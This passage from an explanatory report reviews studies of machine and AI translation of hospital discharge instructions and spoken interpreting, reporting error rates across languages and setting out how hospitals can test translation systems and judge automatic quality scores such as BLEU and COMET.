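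The same arithmetic applies to the 2019 study by Khoong and colleagues, whose sheets averaged 6.5 sentences. In Spanish, 2% of sentences were harmful, and in Chinese, 8%. If those sentences had fallen at random, about 14% of the Spanish sheets and 40% of the Chinese sheets would have contained at least one. The true figures were probably somewhat lower, since errors may cluster in long or badly typed sheets. The 100 sheets had only 15 harmful sentences in Spanish and 50 in Chinese, so the figures could not have been higher than 15% and 50%.

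So if a vendor advertises that 98% of its sentences are free of harmful errors, a hospital should ask how many sheets that makes.

### Large language models in the emergency department

Several teams have since tested large language models on emergency instructions, with better results than in Seattle. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, by Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate in Spanish, Chinese and Russian. Both translated at least 90% of Spanish and Chinese sentences accurately. Kokorelias and colleagues report that in Russian, accuracy was about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, and up to 6% of instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error. They attribute the lower accuracy in Russian more to how clinicians write, with several clauses to a sentence and ordinary words in unusual senses, than to how widely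 the language is spoken.

*Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate* (Khoong, 2024), a conference presentation, reported early results from the same group on 50 real emergency discharge instructions. In Chinese, OpenAI's GPT was accurate 94.6% of the time and Google Translate 89.5%. Google Translate scored 81% in the 2019 study, but that study deliberately included many medication changes, so part of the gain may come from easier text. Google's errors were still associated with grammar mistakes and with sentences telling patients when to come back, which are especially important to get right.

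In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) tested translations into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. An emergency physician wrote four short instruction sheets, adapted from real ones, on abdominal pain, chest pain, a wrist fracture and vaginal bleeding in pregnancy. The team translated them with the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. One professional translator per language scored the results.

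Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful text in two of the four Albanian sheets and one of the four Portuguese ones. Abbreviations caused some of the problems. Google Translate left "PCP" (primary care physician) in English, so a patient told to see her PCP might not know whom to call. In the Albanian sheet about bleeding in pregnancy, one program translated "dates" as appointments.

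Wu and colleagues found no harmful translations from ChatGPT-4. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they tested only 12 translations of four texts, none longer than 109 words. Finding no harmful translations among 12 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%. The Albanian translator also noted that ChatGPT had translated the diagnosis inaccurately on the chest pain and wrist sheets. That translator rated neither error as dangerous, but another might have.

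*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), a conference abstract, describes a stronger design. The researchers picked 53 real instructions at random, typos included, and had Google Translate, ChatGPT-4o and professionals translate each into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Simplified Chinese. Professional interpreters scored the 477 translations blind and often mistook machine translations for human ones. Both programs were non-inferior to the professionals on adequacy, meaning and severity in all three languages, and the frequency of clinically significant errors did not differ significantly between the methods. The abstract gives no error rates, so it is unclear how often the programs or the professionals made such errors.

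The margin in that study was 0.5 points, against 0.2 in Seattle, which made it easier to pass. But the looser margin doesn't explain the disagreement over Chinese, because the AI's Chinese translations in Seattle fell 0.95 points behind on meaning and 0.91 on severity, so they would have failed at 0.5 too. The difference in software is the most likely cause, though the two teams also used different sheets, human translators and raters.

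The best result comes from a Boston hospital. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.5, a large language model from Anthropic, translate 100 randomly chosen free-text sheets into Spanish. Two native Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified interpreters scored the translations, and any score of 3 or below triggered a review. Only one sheet was reviewed, because one reviewer had objected to *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion", and the review accepted it as one of several correct terms.

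The Boston study counted errors by whole sheet, and finding no bad sheets in 100 suggests a true rate below about 3%. The AI in the Seattle study made impactful errors in 8 of 34 Spanish sheets. But the Boston team had refined its instructions to the model on earlier batches of the hospital's own sheets and tested only Spanish, usually the easiest language for these programs.

### Why the figures disagree

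Some of the gap between Boston and Seattle probably comes from the raters. Boston's raters gave Claude's Spanish translations an average of 4.8 for fluency and 5.0 for severity, while Seattle's gave professional human translators 4.20 and 4.69 for Spanish. Claude may have written better Spanish than Seattle's professionals, but it is at least as likely that Seattle's raters were stricter. The two explanations are hard to separate because the Boston team had no human translations for comparison.

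Raters disagree even within one study. Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) found only moderate agreement between raters in five of six languages in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, a study mainly of professionals correcting AI drafts. They suggest that linguists may give more weight to completeness and fluency, while clinicians and families may focus on whether the clinical point comes across. In Seattle, translators made most of the judgements about harm, whereas clinicians made them in the 2019 study. Clinicians are probably better than translators at judging whether an error matters, though translators are probably better at spotting it.

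Studies also set different cut-offs for a bad translation. In Seattle, a severity score of 3 counted as an impactful error. In *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), a study of emergency messages, raters scored overall quality on a five-point scale, and a 3 counted as usable even though a sentence with that score might need checking before use.

These choices can produce very different error rates, as three studies of Vietnamese show. Martos and colleagues found impactful errors in 41% of the AI's sections. Wu and colleagues found no harmful errors from any of their three programs. Rao and colleagues reported that ChatGPT mistranslated 24.2% of sentences and Google Translate 10.6%. Those two percentages equal the number of errors of any severity divided by the 132 sentences, so they include errors of grammar and style. In Russian, Rao and colleagues counted writing the clinic's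 opening hours on the 24-hour clock as an error. The three studies' results therefore can't be compared directly as Vietnamese error rates.

Error rates also depend on the kind of text. Rao and colleagues used standard handouts, as did Brewster's team in 2024, and these have few of the typos that caused errors in Google Translate in 2019. The Seattle team chose sheets that real families had received, but 27 of the 34 consisted of templated text. A hospital can pay a professional to translate a template once and reuse the translation, which Taira and colleagues recommend for general information. Machine translation is most useful for the lines a clinician types for one patient, and only 6 of the Seattle sheets consisted entirely of such lines.

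### Newer models and other medical text

The large language models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier and are well behind the ones that Tencent's team scored on general text in November 2026. Studies with human raters published in 2026 have also covered other kinds of medical writing. In *HealMed* (2026), medical experts checked machine translations of 1,000 medical test items in each of eight languages. On average, they rated the translations above 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy, fluency and completeness. They changed 4.8% of the words overall, ranging from 1.0% in Spanish to 12.1% in German, though the German figure includes formatting repairs. A low share of changed words is only weak evidence that a translated discharge sheet is safe, because one missing "not" can harm a patient.

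Mixing up left and right would be an equally small error with serious consequences. *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* checked for this error in five breast-scan reports, each translated by Gemini, DeepSeek and ChatGPT. All 15 translations kept the correct side. Blinded experts still rated Gemini highest on every measure, so even models of the same type are not interchangeable.

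Results for low-resource languages are mixed. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) compared human and LLM translations of 100 medical documents into Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. Both received high ratings, but the human translations scored significantly higher for medical accuracy and fluency. In the 2025 study by Brewster and colleagues, GPT-4o working alone did worst in Armenian and Somali but matched professional translators in Bengali, which researchers have usually classed as a language with a small digital footprint. That classification therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a particular model will translate a language.

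Machine translation into Somali has done badly in each test. Jue, a physician at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, gave the hospital's translators phrases that ChatGPT and Google Translate had produced, without the original English. They found nonsense and invented words in Somali, Amharic and Tigrinya. The test was small and used isolated phrases, but its Somali results are consistent with those at Seattle Children's, where 92% of Somali sections had impactful errors. A hospital should treat every machine-translated Somali sheet as doubtful until its own translators have checked a sample from the program it uses.

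## How often AI interpreting of speech goes wrong

Researchers have counted errors in translated discharge sheets for years, but few have done the same for speech. Most of the data come from three comparisons published between May and August 2026, and their results differ about as much as those of the studies of written text. In one, an AI interpreter conveyed meaning nearly as well as certified human interpreters. In another, a third of the passages from Google Translate's voice mode contained an error that could affect care.

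### What speech adds

Speech recognition can get words wrong that would be clear in writing. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant that talks to patients by phone, describes software that transcribed the Spanish "sí" (yes) as the letter C or the English word "see", which can turn a patient's answer into a wrong confirmation. Recognisers that cover several languages also tend to make more errors than those built for one. An AI interpreter has to handle at least two languages, and some patients switch between them mid-sentence.

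Accents cause trouble even without translation. *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that an AI phone receptionist called EMMA struggled with Yorkshire accents in Rotherham, in the north of England, and some patients gave up and went to the surgery in person. Those patients knew the call had failed. A patient whose accent an AI interpreter misunderstands may not notice, because the mistranslation can sound confident and is in a language she can't follow.

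People also interrupt each other, restart sentences and stop to think, so the software has to decide when a speaker has finished. If a patient says "It doesn't hurt", pauses, and adds "unless I cough", the software may already have sent the first half to the doctor as a complete answer.

Pronouns are harder in conversation because speakers leave so much out. The Spanish "tiene fiebre" can mean that he, she or you have a fever, and if a mother has brought two children to the clinic, only the context shows which one is ill. Researchers at the University of Limerick reviewed studies from 2017 to 2024 in which doctors used Google Translate with patients. They explain in MedBound Times' *AI translation is Replacing Interpreters in GP Care* that the app got pronouns, numbers and gender wrong, struggled with dialects and sometimes produced fluent text that nobody had said. They found no evidence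 that anyone had tested it for patient safety in general practice. Newer software may make fewer of these mistakes, but it should still be tested for them.

Finally, a listener can't go back over the words as a reader can. Lopez Vera points out that software may translate the same term differently within one conversation. A patient could compare the two words on a printed sheet, but when she only hears them, she may conclude that she has two illnesses. Some products show a running transcript on screen, which helps a patient who can read it and is well enough to look.

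### How a misheard word becomes a fluent sentence

Suppose an English-speaking patient in a Madrid clinic, a few days after an operation, says "There is some extra bleeding." The speech recogniser mistakes "is" for "isn't" and writes "There isn't some extra bleeding." The mistake can be detected only in this transcript, where the wording is unnatural because an English speaker would have said "isn't any".

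Some systems then tidy the text before translating it. LingualAI, an app developed at UTHealth Houston, does this using the earlier conversation and a medical vocabulary. Tidying can correct a garbled drug name, but here it could just as easily change "some" to "any" and remove the clue. Even without this step, a good translation model would write ordinary Spanish for "there is no extra bleeding", and the synthetic voice would read it out clearly, so the doctor would hear good news and move on to the next question.

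A better translation model would not have helped, and a bilingual reviewer who saw only the written English and the Spanish would have approved the translation. The patient could have caught the error if the screen had shown an English transcript. Otherwise, it would come to light only through the conversation, for instance if the doctor asked how often she was changing the dressing.

### An AI interpreter against certified interpreters

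*Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the app's developers compared it with certified medical interpreters in English and Spanish. They wrote three scripts for ear, nose and throat visits, with 18 lines for the clinician and 15 for the patient, and two pairs of native speakers acted them out. The app and two certified interpreters each translated every line in both directions. Nine bilingual clinicians then rated the recordings from 1 to 5 on twelve qualities, without being told which came from the app.

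The team allowed the AI to score up to 0.30 points below the interpreters. It passed on medical terminology (a gap of 0.07), meaning (0.13) and completeness (0.14). It failed on the other nine measures, including clarity (0.50), overall quality (0.58) and fluency, which had the widest gap (1.13). The AI's voice paused in odd places and read reassuring lines, such as one about swelling going down, in a mechanical rhythm. With a margin of 0.20, as in the Seattle study of discharge sheets, the AI passed only on terminology, though the team ran that check on just two of the three scripts.

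The AI's average of 4.70 for meaning, against the interpreters' 4.82, could reflect many slightly awkward translations or a few that were badly wrong. Singh and colleagues reviewed the errors and found that most concerned delivery rather than meaning, but they did not grade them by harm. The raters agreed only modestly (0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their number fell from eight on the first script to four on the last as they tired.

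The conditions favoured the software because the actors followed a script without interruptions or background noise. However, the synthetic voice may have revealed that the interpreter was an AI and lowered its marks.

LingualAI took 9.7 seconds on average to translate a message. Singh and colleagues consider this short enough for smooth turn-taking, which seems generous because the delays add up to about 1 minute 47 seconds over one of their eleven-line scripts, and people tend to talk while they wait. The system's attraction is its price, which Singh and colleagues estimated at 3 to 4 cents for a ten-minute conversation, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for an interpreter by phone or video.

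### Google Translate on doctors' own words

Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, took 14 passages of doctors' speech from recordings of outpatient visits. The passages averaged 78.5 words and kept every "um" and half-finished thought. In early 2026, an investigator read each passage into Google Translate's voice mode on an iPhone, once for each of six languages. Human interpreters worked from the original recordings. Professional translators translated all the results back into English, and a clinician judged which errors mattered medically without knowing the language or source of each translation.

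Google Translate made clinically significant errors in 28 of 84 passages (33.3%) and the interpreters in 4 (4.8%). The gap varied a great deal by language:

| Language | Google Translate, of 14 passages | Human interpreter, of 14 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |

One doctor said "every morning even if you don't have a headache", and the translation was "if you don't have a headache every morning". If the instruction was for a preventive medicine, a patient following the translation might skip it on days she had a headache. In another passage, a doctor explained that in an autoimmune disease the body attacks itself, but the translation mentioned "self-prevention" and left the disease out.

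The Amharic results suggest that human interpreting can be unreliable too. The interpreter's Amharic version differed from the doctor's words in 9 of the 14 passages, compared with 6 for Google Translate, and the two made nearly the same number of errors that mattered. The interpreters had completed four-week courses and worked locally, but none held national certification. Feinberg and colleagues caution that the Amharic result may be due to the individual interpreter or the back-translation rather than the language.

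The sample was small, with 14 passages per language, so the two errors in Spanish would fit a true error rate anywhere from about 2% to 43%. The clinician was supposed to review only the passages that researchers had marked as linguistically wrong, yet 8 Burmese passages were counted as clinically wrong and only 4 as linguistically wrong. The paper does not explain this, so the ranking of languages is less certain than the overall gap between the app and the interpreters.

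A passage of 78 words is also much longer than the sentences in most written studies, so a rate of one in three is not directly comparable with theirs. But a visit may contain several such passages. At the Spanish rate of 14.3%, a visit with five of them would have about a 54% chance of at least one clinically significant error, assuming errors are independent.

### ChatGPT, Google Translate and UD Talk in Taiwan

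For *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 real heart and lung consultations at a Taiwanese hospital, containing 2,450 remarks. They typed the transcripts into Google Translate and ChatGPT (GPT-4o). A research assistant read the transcripts aloud to UD Talk, a Japanese live-caption app that relies mainly on Google's translation technology. Eight medical interpreters then scored the translations of 40 selected remarks for accuracy from 0 to 5. The median score was 5 for ChatGPT and 2 for each of the other two.

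In one remark, a relative stumbled while saying that the patient's kidney readings were very bad and that he could have no more injections. Google Translate and UD Talk both produced Japanese that referred to the index finger of his kidney. When a patient complained that his head felt heavy and full, both translated "heavy and full" as "swollen".

ChatGPT translated the kidney reading correctly but changed the second half of the sentence. In its Japanese version, the relative says that someone had told them injections were out of the question. The original doesn't say this, and a doctor might now look for a colleague's advice that nobody gave. The interpreters praised ChatGPT for restructuring fragments and making implied meaning explicit, but human interpreters' codes of ethics caution against that kind of help because it can add things the speaker never said.

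The gap between the programs is probably smaller in ordinary use. An investigator picked the 40 remarks after seeing the translations and left out any that all three had translated identically. ChatGPT's instructions also identified each speaker and the type of clinic, which helps when a language leaves out pronouns.

In the study, UD Talk received speech and Google Translate received text, yet their output was identical for 87% of the remarks. Speech recognition therefore changed little when one person read carefully into a microphone, and most of the low marks came from the translation step. Recognition would be harder with real patients speaking over one another.

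### What the three studies leave out

None of the three studies tested an AI interpreter in a live visit. Singh and colleagues used actors, Feinberg and colleagues had an investigator reread doctors' words, and Chao and colleagues worked from transcripts. So none measured what happens when a real patient mishears, interrupts or gives up. Earlier studies did put spoken translation apps into real visits, but they mostly asked the participants how it went. In research cited by Feinberg and colleagues, health professionals said they had achieved their goals in over 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the communication in only 54%, and nobody checked the translations.

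The evidence on patients' own speech is even more limited. The only comparison to cover Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili, by Feinberg and colleagues, tested only doctors' words, so it did not measure how well AI interprets speakers of those languages when they describe symptoms. Singh and colleagues tested patients' lines in Spanish and found that meaning was preserved about as well as in the other direction. Chao and colleagues included patients and relatives, but only from Chinese into Japanese. Language models have also changed since these tests, and Chao and colleagues caution that their results for GPT-4o may not hold for newer models.

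### Why word error rate is a poor guide

Vendors usually report the quality of speech recognition as a word error rate, which is the number of words the software substituted, dropped or added, divided by the number of words the speaker said.

A transcript with a lower word error rate can be more dangerous. If a transcript of the seven-word sentence "Well, um, there is some extra bleeding" drops "well" and "um", it has two errors, a rate of 29%, but keeps the meaning. Changing "is" to "isn't" reverses the meaning, yet counts as only one error, a rate of 14%.

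Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, examined 298 imperfect software transcripts of patients speaking English. Some came from real phone calls after cataract surgery, conducted by an AI agent from Ufonia, where several of the researchers work. The rest came from mock primary-care consultations. Two clinicians compared each transcript with the correct version and judged whether the errors would change their understanding of the patient's condition, rating the clinical impact as none, minimal or significant.

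Word error rate correlated only weakly with the clinicians' judgements of each error's impact. Scores that compare the meaning of two texts did somewhat better, but no existing measure was reliable. The clinicians agreed on 79% of the items before discussing them, and most of their disagreements were about whether an error had no impact or a minimal one.

The team then had a large language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, make the same judgement. On 50 test items, it matched the clinicians' final verdict 90% of the time, while the two clinicians' own first answers matched that verdict 94% and 80% of the time. A hospital could use such a judge to compare products before buying one, but not during a visit, because the judge needs the correct transcript to compare against. The sample also doesn't measure how often recognition fails, since the team excluded every perfect transcript.

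*Beyond WER* (2026) reports a test of AI scribes (software that listens to a visit and drafts the clinician's note) on 272 simulated consultations with and without background noise. Some of the output was unsafe even with clean audio. With noise, safety violations rose markedly while triage decisions stayed fairly stable, so a hospital that checked only for changes in triage decisions would have missed the problem.

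A more useful test checks whether the translation preserves the important facts. *Ouvia* (2026), a framework for judging speech translation from English into Portuguese, has a language model write questions about the original passage, covering details such as doses and allergies. A human rater uses them to check the translation. Such a test would count a wrong dose as an error but ignore a missing "um".

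### Errors that reach the medical record

A spoken mistake can remain on record after the conversation if software writes it into the patient's notes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, 2026) tested this with five scripted visits in Spanish and English. Three medical students played the patient, the clinician and an interpreter who made 20 deliberate errors. In August 2025, two commercial AI scribes produced notes from the recordings. One scribe's notes included 11 of the errors, and the other's included 12.

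One scribe copied 8 of the 10 mistakes in interpreting the patient, but only 3 of the 10 in interpreting the clinician. For the other scribe, the counts were 10 and 2. When a patient said that his throat itched and the interpreter said that it burned, both notes recorded burning, which a later doctor would have no reason to doubt.

Some errors in the notes were less obvious. A clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, either of which can indicate bleeding in the gut. The interpreter asked only about red blood, and the patient said no. Both scribes recorded that the patient had denied black stools, although the interpreter never asked her about them.

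A correct note can also hide an interpreting error. The clinician told a patient to take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, and the interpreter said every four. Both notes recorded six, so anyone who checked the record would not see that the patient had been told the wrong interval. A hospital investigating a suspected interpreting error therefore needs the audio or a transcript in both languages.

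A human interpreter made all 20 errors in the sample. A scribe listening to an AI interpreter would face the same problem, perhaps with fewer clues, since synthetic speech carries no hesitation. The interpreter left out that a child wheezed at night, but one scribe recovered this detail, apparently from the original Spanish. A scribe that receives only the English translation can't recover details this way.

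### Hospital trials now under way

Monash Health, a large public health service in Melbourne, is trialling an AI interpreter that it is developing with the company Heidi. In June, Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* that the trial was running in hospitals and clinics, initially in ten languages, and that professional interpreters would continue to handle complex and sensitive conversations. About 45% of Monash Health's patients speak a language other than English at home, so the trial could produce the live evidence that the 2026 comparisons lack. The announcement included no accuracy or error figures and no description of how the partners would count mistakes.

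An earlier pilot in Northern Ireland put a handheld device that handles 108 languages into two emergency departments and at least 20 general practices. Digital Health's *Translation tech for patients trialled in Northern Ireland*, written while the pilot was still running between September 2024 and March 2025, reported where the device had been placed but gave no measure of how well it translated. The number of languages a device handles is little guide to its quality in any one of them, since quality can vary between languages, as it does between Spanish and Burmese in Google Translate.

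St James's Hospital in Dublin booked interpreters 9,382 times in 2025. In the summer of 2026, it asked companies for a product that staff could use in urgent situations and for quick questions about medical history. Its requirements include the quality of translation in a medical context (Mc Donagh, 2026, *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*). A medical history comes from the patient's side of the conversation, where the evidence is weakest. The hospital's most requested languages are Ukrainian, Russian, Romanian, Portuguese and Polish. None of the three 2026 comparisons covered any of them, so St James's would have to run its own tests in those languages before relying on a product.

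## Testing a system before use in languages with little data

A published error rate describes one program in one language, and few published tests cover low-resource languages. Before a hospital sends out Tigrinya or Haitian Creole instructions that no human has checked, it needs to test the exact product it will use in that language.

Good results in English, or from a stronger model, can be a poor guide to how a system will perform in a language with little data. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models matched English and Hausa questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers from −1 (harmful) to 2 (correct). Five small models, of the kind a clinic can run on its own computer, averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A frontier model scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. The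 models were answering questions rather than translating, but a hospital could be similarly misled if a vendor's test results came from a larger model than the one in its product.

### The steps of a test

A test that could clear a system for one language would go roughly like this:

1. Staff draw a random sample of real messages from the hospital's own records, typos and abbreviations included, and remove the patients' names.
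2. They add a separate set of messages chosen for danger, with doses, units, negations, left and right, and the warning signs that should bring a patient back. They report this set separately, because messages picked for difficulty overstate the everyday error rate.
3. Professional translators translate the same messages from scratch, without seeing the machine's version.
4. Bilingual raters score both versions without knowing which is which.
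5. Before anyone sees the scores, the hospital fixes how far the AI may fall behind the professionals and how many harmful errors it will accept.
6. The hospital repeats the test whenever the vendor changes the model or the hospital changes its instructions to it.

The pass mark needs both a margin on the average score and a limit on errors. A margin alone, like the 0.2 points in the Seattle study, can hide one reversed instruction among many good ones. Using only a limit on errors ignores that the professionals in the Seattle study also made errors that could affect care.

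Repeating the test costs less than running it the first time, because the professional translations can be reused and raters only need to look at output that has changed. The hospital should keep the test messages private. If they end up in a model's training data, a later version may score better on them without translating other messages any better.

*Labadain-MedQA* used much of this design for its 100 Tetun documents. Two Tetun-speaking health professionals, rating blind, gave the human translations an average of 4.53 out of 5 for medical accuracy and those by Gemini 2.5 Flash 4.18. The gap of 0.35 would fail a margin of 0.2. However, the texts were study flashcards and general patient information, and the raters did not grade errors by harm.

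### Finding raters who agree

Low-resource languages may have few qualified raters, and a hospital should check the ones it finds. For *SSA-COMET* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues collected ratings of news translations in 13 African language pairs. Each candidate first rated 22 translations, including two repeats to check whether they scored the same translation similarly both times. The team then chose the best two candidates for each language pair and paid each about $590 for 3,300 ratings.

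The chosen raters still disagreed in some languages. On 300 translations that both scored, the rank correlation between them (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.78 for Kikuyu but 0.11 for Zulu. The Zulu translations were generally better, so the raters may have had only small differences to rank.

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, found that human raters agreed much less when they had to mark and classify every error, and also when they worked in languages with little data. A hospital mostly needs to know whether a patient could come to harm, which is a simpler question only if the raters share a definition of harm.

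Gabriel and colleagues' two raters agreed well on whether an answer was correct (0.70, where 1 is perfect) but poorly on whether it was harmful (0.22). Nearly all the disputes concerned garbled or evasive Hausa in reply to an emergency. One rater called these answers harmful because the patient would not learn to seek urgent care, while the other saw no harmful advice in them. The team then made it a rule that failing to convey urgent advice counts as harm. The first rater had flagged 38% of the small models' Hausa answers as harmful, and under the rule the figure was 25%. A hospital should write its rule for what counts as harm before the test and include an example of a warning sign mistranslated into nonsense.

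### How many messages

Suppose the raters find no harmful errors in 100 randomly chosen messages. If the true rate of harmful errors were 3%, the chance of this result would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5%. So the hospital can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3%. It can't rule out a rate of 1%, because a system with that rate would produce the same result 37% of the time.

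Ruling out a harmful error rate of 1% with the same confidence takes 299 messages without a harmful error. When a test finds no harmful errors, the upper limit on the rate is approximately three divided by the number of messages. If one message contains a harmful error, the hospital needs 473 messages in total to rule out the same rate.

It may be worth planning to test 473 messages rather than 299. A very good system that makes one harmful error per thousand messages would have about a 26% chance of making at least one in 299, and so failing a test that allows none. If the hospital tests 473 messages and allows one harmful error, that system's chance of failing falls to about 8%.

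The calculations assume that the messages are independent. A hundred sheets built from the same template count as closer to one message than to a hundred. The hospital must also use the same unit throughout, either sentences or whole sheets.

A test of this size is feasible. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), two experts independently rated 300 blinded samples in each of six languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. At the prices Haynes reports, professionally translating 300 messages of 50 words each would cost $1,500 to $4,500, and raters would cost extra. Translating 300 full discharge sheets of 500 words each would cost ten times as much, so several hospitals might share the work.

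### What the automatic scores compute

Because raters are scarce, researchers often use software to score translations. BLEU, the best-known score, requires a professional translation for comparison. It measures how many of the output's words, and sequences of two, three and four words, also appear in the professional version, with a penalty for output that is too short.

Suppose the professional translation is "You must not put weight on your left leg" (in English here for convenience). "You must put weight on your left leg" gets a BLEU score of about 68 out of 100. "Keep all weight off the left leg" gets 0, because it shares no run of three words with the professional translation. BLEU therefore gives a much higher score to the sentence that could injure the patient.

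BLEU can still be useful for its original purpose. *What do the metrics mean?* (Downie and Moorkens, 2026) explains that its developers wanted to know quickly whether a change had improved their system. BLEU measures how close a translation is to an existing one, not whether it is fit for a particular use. Spelling also affects the score. In *Labadain-MedQA*, removing accents and apostrophes and replacing hyphens with spaces raised it from 23.5 to 26.7, although the translations had not improved.

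BERTScore also compares the output with a professional translation, but it uses a language model to represent each word by its meaning in context. It pairs every word with its closest match in the other text and averages the similarities, so it gives credit for synonyms. But if the output drops "not", the other words may all still have close matches, and the score may fall only slightly.

LaBSE turns a text into a list of 768 numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, where 1 is a perfect match. It can compare texts in different languages without a professional translation. *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding* (2020) introduced it as a model that covers 109 languages and does well at finding matching sentences in large collections. A model mostly needs to recognise the subject to find the translation of a sentence about a leg among sentences about other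 things. An instruction and its opposite share a subject, so they can get similar numbers.

Length is another problem, because LaBSE ignores text beyond a certain limit. To address this, *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) also split each text into 250-word pieces and averaged them. This helps when a discharge sheet is so long that the score may otherwise cover only its opening, but averaging can make a single mistranslated line harder to detect.

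COMET is a model trained on human ratings of past translations. It predicts a rating from the original, the system's output and a professional translation, but it can miss details that matter in medicine. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that COMET was not sensitive enough to differences in numbers and names, so a wrong dose might lower the score only slightly. Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, noted that BLEU is sensitive to such changes, although it agrees less well with human judgement overall. They got better results by adding word-level information to trained metrics such as COMET.

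A hospital can test a translation-quality score before relying on it. Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, built 1,031 pairs of translations that differed by one planted error, such as a swapped pronoun or a missing subject. Every score they tried could tell a reasonable translation from scrambled words, but each missed some of the planted errors. The same method would work with dropped negations, changed units and doses ten times too high. If removing "not" barely changes a score, the hospital can't rely on that score to approve a system for medical use.

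### How the scores do in low-resource languages

Li and colleagues measured how closely automatic scores followed human ratings in ten African language pairs. The table gives rank correlations for some of these pairs. chrF++ resembles BLEU but also compares short runs of letters, and SSA-COMET is the team's version of COMET, trained on African ratings. Emakhuwa is a language of Mozambique.

| Score | Average of ten pairs | Amharic | Kikuyu | Emakhuwa |
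|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| chrF++ | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| SSA-COMET | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

Standard COMET did worse on average than BLEU, the cruder score it was meant to improve on. This is likely because most of the human ratings used to train COMET are for European languages (*AfriScience-MT*, 2026). Training on ratings for African languages helped a great deal, but less for Emakhuwa, which was missing from the text used to train the underlying language model. All of these results come from news sentences, and none measures whether a score catches harmful medical errors.

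Scores can also miss complete failures. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) looked at translations that human raters had marked below 10 out of 100, many of them in the wrong language, dialect or script. They graded each score on how many of these it caught and how few false alarms it raised. For Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, a second human rater got 78%, the best automatic judge 67% and COMET 30%. The researchers picked the best cut-off for each score after seeing the human ratings, so a hospital choosing one in advance would probably do worse. But in Icelandic, several automatic judges did better than the second human.

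Large language models now look like the strongest automatic judges of translation. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), scores from a judge built on Gemini 3 Flash correlated with native speakers' ratings at 0.73 or higher in Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian, while COMET and chrF++ reached at most 0.62 in any language tested. Almaghout and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested four models across 70 language pairs and two public test sets. The models sometimes agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, but they were unreliable in most settings and often failed to flag the wrong language variant.

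*M-GATE* (2026) points out that a judge needs to be at least as proficient in the language as the system it is judging, which is least likely in low-resource languages. A model judge is still useful for comparing products or finding messages that a human should read first. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends that people also rate at least a small subset.

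### Four models and 22 documents

In March 2026, Anyaegbuna and colleagues reported a large test that used only automatic scores. They took 11 vaccine information statements from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and 11 leaflets from the American Cancer Society, all with existing professional translations. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translated each into eight languages. The researchers classed Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese as high-resource, Korean and Arabic as medium, and Tagalog and Haitian Creole as low.

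Each model then translated its output back into English without access to the original, and LaBSE compared the result with the original. Claude averaged 0.987, GPT-5.1 0.957, Kimi 0.940 and Gemini 0.921. The study gives 0.948 for the low-resource languages and 0.952 for the high-resource ones (p = 0.066). These two figures may be swapped, because the study's table of languages averages to about 0.953 for the two low-resource languages and 0.949 for the four high-resource ones. Either way, the gap is much smaller than the 0.05 that the team treats as meaningful.

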